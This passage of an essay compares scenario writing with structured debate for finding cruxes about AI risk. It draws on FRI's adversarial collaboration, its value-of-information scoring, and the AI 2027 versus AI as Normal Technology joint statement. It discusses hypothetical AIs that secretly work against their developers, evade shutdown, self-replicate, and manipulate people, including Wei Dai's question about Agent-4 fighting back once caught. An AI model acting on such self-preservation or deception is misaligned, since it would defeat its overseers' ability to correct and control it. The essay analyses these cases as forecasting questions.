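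The authors suggest another reason on their website. Writing a scenario for your own favourite policy may reveal problems you would rather not publish, and writing one for your opponent's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. Supporters of a halt already have papers that make their case, and a story in which the halt nearly fails in 2036 would mostly help the other side. Those who doubt that superintelligence is coming have even less reason to take part. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start.

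It is also unclear who would read a rival plan. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one person doubted that such an odd document could persuade ordinary politicians. Another guessed that politicians' staff read it, and that *AI 2027* had helped Kokotajlo get an interview with Bernie Sanders. An unknown author with a better plan could hardly count on the same attention.

On 4 December, Mowshowitz (2026) was still asking in *Being Against Handoverism* for "an actually better plan" than letting AIs take charge. The only tolerable one he knew of was not building superintelligence. If somebody does write a better plan as a scenario, it may well be a trainee working with the AI Futures Project. Veld wrote his branch of *AI 2027* on the MATS training programme, and MATS's *AI Futures Project* page offers projects on further branches, including "detailed theories of victory".

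## Do scenarios find disagreements that direct debate misses?

Most of the people Larsen invited to write rival plans argued with him instead. That would matter little if argument were the better way to find out where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose persuasion tournament had won a separate $75,000 prize from Open Philanthropy, has measured how well argument does this.

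### Eight weeks of organised argument

In FRI's tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments, so FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

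Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated eleven "concerned" people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, both tried to summarise the other's view and then find cruxes.

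The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, not to anything the sceptics had said.

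Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two groups. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked each group for the other side's best arguments, each gave roughly the list the other side gave for itself. A commenter on FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed one exception. The concerned group accurately repeated the sceptics' argument that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, but the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

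### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which events would settle by 2030. FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI then calculated the question's value of information (VOI), which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast:

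VOI = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p × log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here C means the answer to the crux is yes, and U means the catastrophe happens. D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q.

Take an invented forecaster who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and considers two questions, also invented:

| By 2030... | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | VOI |
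|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers catch a leading AI secretly working against them | 25% | 50% | 10% | 0.036 |
| An AI deliberately kills 100,000 people | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 0.005 |

For the first question, D is 0.097 if the answer is yes and 0.016 if it is no, so the VOI is 0.25 × 0.097 + 0.75 × 0.016, or about 0.036. That is about 17% of the maximum VOI for this forecaster, which is 0.217 for knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

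The killings would alarm the forecaster much more, but the second question scores only about a seventh as much because the answer is very probably no. Scenarios tend to contain many events like this, which FRI calls "red flags" and lists separately.

Real questions scored lower than the first invented one. Even when FRI took only each person's most informative question, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

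### A twentieth of the gap

VOI describes one person's uncertainty. To study disagreement, FRI also took each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant and calculated how far apart the two could expect to be after learning the answer to a question. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

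The median pair for this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

| Chance of catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which FRI combined into about 22%. By FRI's logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of their disagreement. The report converts this to 1.2 percentage points, though weighting the gaps after a yes and after a no by their probabilities gives a reduction of about 1 point.

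A yes would push them further apart, so all the expected improvement comes from a no, which would reassure Yael and barely affect Blake. Rosenberg and his colleagues give an invented example of a much better crux, though nobody in the project found one like it. In the example, one person puts the risk at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove about 99% of their dispute.

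Each group found it most informative to ask whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were five well-known alignment researchers. If those researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change. Questions about faster American economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models, two popular subjects of argument, had no informational value for the median person in either group.

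The study had only eleven people on each side, so many of the rankings could have come out differently with different participants. It gives stronger evidence that two months of well-organised argument can leave a disagreement almost unchanged than it does for the rankings.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

People in other fields don't change their minds especially often either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had worked with their opponents. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that they now knew when each theory held.

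According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to FRI's earlier tournament found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then happened. This counts against the superforecasters' judgement of AI in the short run. But *Roots of Disagreement* had found that progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux, so a sceptic could admit the mistake and still put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%.

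*Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to extract the main arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast, where both optimists and pessimists have been guests. Like FRI, it found that people disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. This method takes much less effort to outline the debate than bringing people together. However, it can only use what people have already said, so it is unlikely to find an assumption that both sides have missed.

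Other researchers have asked whether language models could find these disagreements. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to list four to eight smaller questions on which a forecast depends, identify which of them would divide reasonable forecasters, and then state two premises that directly contradict each other. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, cites the journal version of FRI's study.

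### A workshop that couldn't find a disagreement

In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI would change the world gradually over decades, as electricity and the internet did. In July, Kapoor and Larsen went to a two-day workshop with Nicholas Carlini, another computer scientist, where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both teams revised and published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

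The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They agreed that before then, automating one part of AI research will mostly leave another part as the bottleneck. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, "though only barely".

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They agreed that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, though they didn't expect it. Both teams wanted more transparency from AI companies, and neither would let current AIs run critical systems on their own.

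The main remaining dispute is about where strong AGI could come from. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AIs fully automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it will need a long period of feedback from use in the real world. They expect humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* had drawn much the same contrast. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could control a superhuman AI without first aligning it.

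These questions clearly matter to both sides, but they weren't new. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side had already disputed six of the essay's claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The joint statement is more useful for correcting mistaken assumptions about where the two sides disagree. For example, it shows that Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to stall or consider alignment solved.

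The agreement about the near future also depended on when the two teams met. At the time of the statement, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project announced that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. If the two teams held the workshop again now, they would probably find a near-term disagreement quickly.

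### Why one side stayed with essays

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have said directly why they haven't written a scenario. The joint statement comes closest to giving a reason, saying that they consider the end of a gradual route to strong AGI "outside the horizon that can be reasonably foreseen and planned for". That view would give them little reason to write a dated story about it. They have announced plans on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to expand the essay into a book, due in 2027.

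Sceptics may also need scenarios less. A commenter on FRI's summary pointed out that people who expect the future to resemble the past can appeal to history, while people who expect a sudden break have to explain how it would happen.

But debate without a scenario leaves the middle of the process vague. A reader of the joint statement asked the *AI 2027* authors whether AI would still be a normal technology if, by 2027, AIs did 60–70% of AI research tasks while humans still supplied the creative ideas. The statement's main text suggests that it would, but according to a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. A dated scenario would have to show roughly when that happened and what changed.

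### Wei Dai's question

The best example of a story exposing a gap is Wei Dai's question about why Agent-4 doesn't fight back in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*. Written as a list of premises, the relevant part of the plot looks fine:

- Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain.
- It is extremely capable and helps to run the company's network security.
- Researchers discover what it is doing.
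- The company cuts off the shared memory that its copies use.

A forecaster could give each of these a reasonable probability without noticing a problem. The problem appears when they are put in order, because Agent-4 had time to react between the discovery and the cut-off. Dai's objection depends on who knew what and when, which a list of premises usually leaves out.

Kokotajlo's reply, published in the team's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, replaces this gap with several smaller assumptions about Agent-4's political skill, the committee's secrecy and the risks of an early escape. Researchers could study some of these separately, for example by testing whether models that are excellent at research are also good at manipulating people.

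FRI's participants had already reached this general subject in 2023, since their best question asks whether AI can avoid being switched off. The answer wouldn't show what such an AI would do if it discovered that its makers had caught it. Dai's question would probably also score low on VOI. If a sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone will catch such a capable AI by 2030, its reaction matters only in that 2%, and learning the answer can hardly change the sceptic's overall forecast. In a scenario, the capable and treacherous AI already exists, so a sceptic can argue about what it would do without first agreeing that such an AI is likely.

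FRI also didn't ask participants in its study how they would react if several cruxes came true together. It acknowledges that the events are presumably related, but it has no data on the combinations. A scenario writer can't avoid combinations, because each event happens in a world that earlier events have already changed.

The sceptics' forecasts contain an even larger gap. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore expect people to stay in charge for about 350 years after AI has overtaken them at most cognitive work. FRI still can't fully explain this, and asking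 a few sceptics to write a scenario covering the 2100s might help.

Scenarios can also expose political gaps. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's advice about testing policies with scenarios that every concrete scenario contains an unstated assumption about who may overrule whom. Kokotajlo told another reader that he counts it against a plan if it works only when a major power acts significantly against its own incentives. He doesn't reject such a plan outright, because its author might have good evidence that a particular president will behave irrationally in the required way.

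However, Dai's example doesn't show that writing a story makes its author fix the problem, because Kokotajlo had thought of the objection before publication and didn't change the ending.

### Too many changes at once

A scenario can also make it harder to see which assumptions matter. Suppose a rival scenario changes five yes-or-no assumptions and humanity survives. Those assumptions can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and readers have seen only two, the original and the rival. One change may have been enough for humanity to survive, with the other four making no difference. To find out, somebody would have to write at least five more versions, changing one assumption in each, and few people want to write the same story that many times. Even those versions wouldn't show whether two changes matter only in combination. Veld limited how much he changed in *AI 2027* because it is hard to tell which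 of many changes matter.

Readers of *AI 2027* sometimes focused on a detail that mattered little to its forecast. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, discussed the scenario on their podcast and gave most weight to whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver thought people could often spot a manipulator, while Konnikova thought this was much easier in poker, where everybody expects deceit. The *AI 2027* team replied that AI would probably be good at manipulation, but that the overall forecast would stay the same even if AI wasn't. Silver and Konnikova could have learned this beforehand from a list of premises that showed how much each one affected the conclusion.

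The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who goes by Philip, raised a more promising objection. He expected AI to be superhuman on all public benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but to stay weak in fields where a few specialists or companies own the necessary data and have good reason to ration it. Lifland said this was "exactly the sort of disagreement that we were aiming to draw out", and that the team's separate timelines forecast already estimated the gap between benchmarks and real work. Philip replied that the forecast left out two of his four concerns. The scenario got Philip's attention, but the argument quickly turned to the forecast behind it, where he could be more specific about what he thought was missing.

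The other danger is that readers can mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. FRI's sceptics worried about both this and missing detail, at least according to their opponents. When FRI asked concerned participants for the sceptics' best arguments, Yael mentioned the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying", while Pascal wrote that such a story was "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". Both complaints can be fair, because a missing story suggests that nobody has worked out the details, but writing one shows at most that the outcome is possible.

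Many readers treated the date in *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. One accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that there was "a year left", or perhaps two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, because the team had never claimed to know when AGI would come and had spread its probabilities over the next few years. The reader replied that many others had understood it the same way. In the week after the scenario came out, Max Harms had predicted a backlash from such readers on MIRI's site and wished that *AI 2027* had warned of it more prominently.

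Scenarios and scored questions would probably work better together. A story like *AI 2027* could supply questions that nobody had thought to ask, and people on both sides could then estimate how much each answer would change their minds. Foresight did part of this when it put its scenarios' milestones on Metaculus. FRI has published calculators for its measures and invited readers to improve on its best cruxes, so anyone with a scenario and a few willing opponents could try the combination. Questions like Wei Dai's would need a separate score, calculated as if the story had come true up to that point, because otherwise the sceptics' low probabilities would hide them again.
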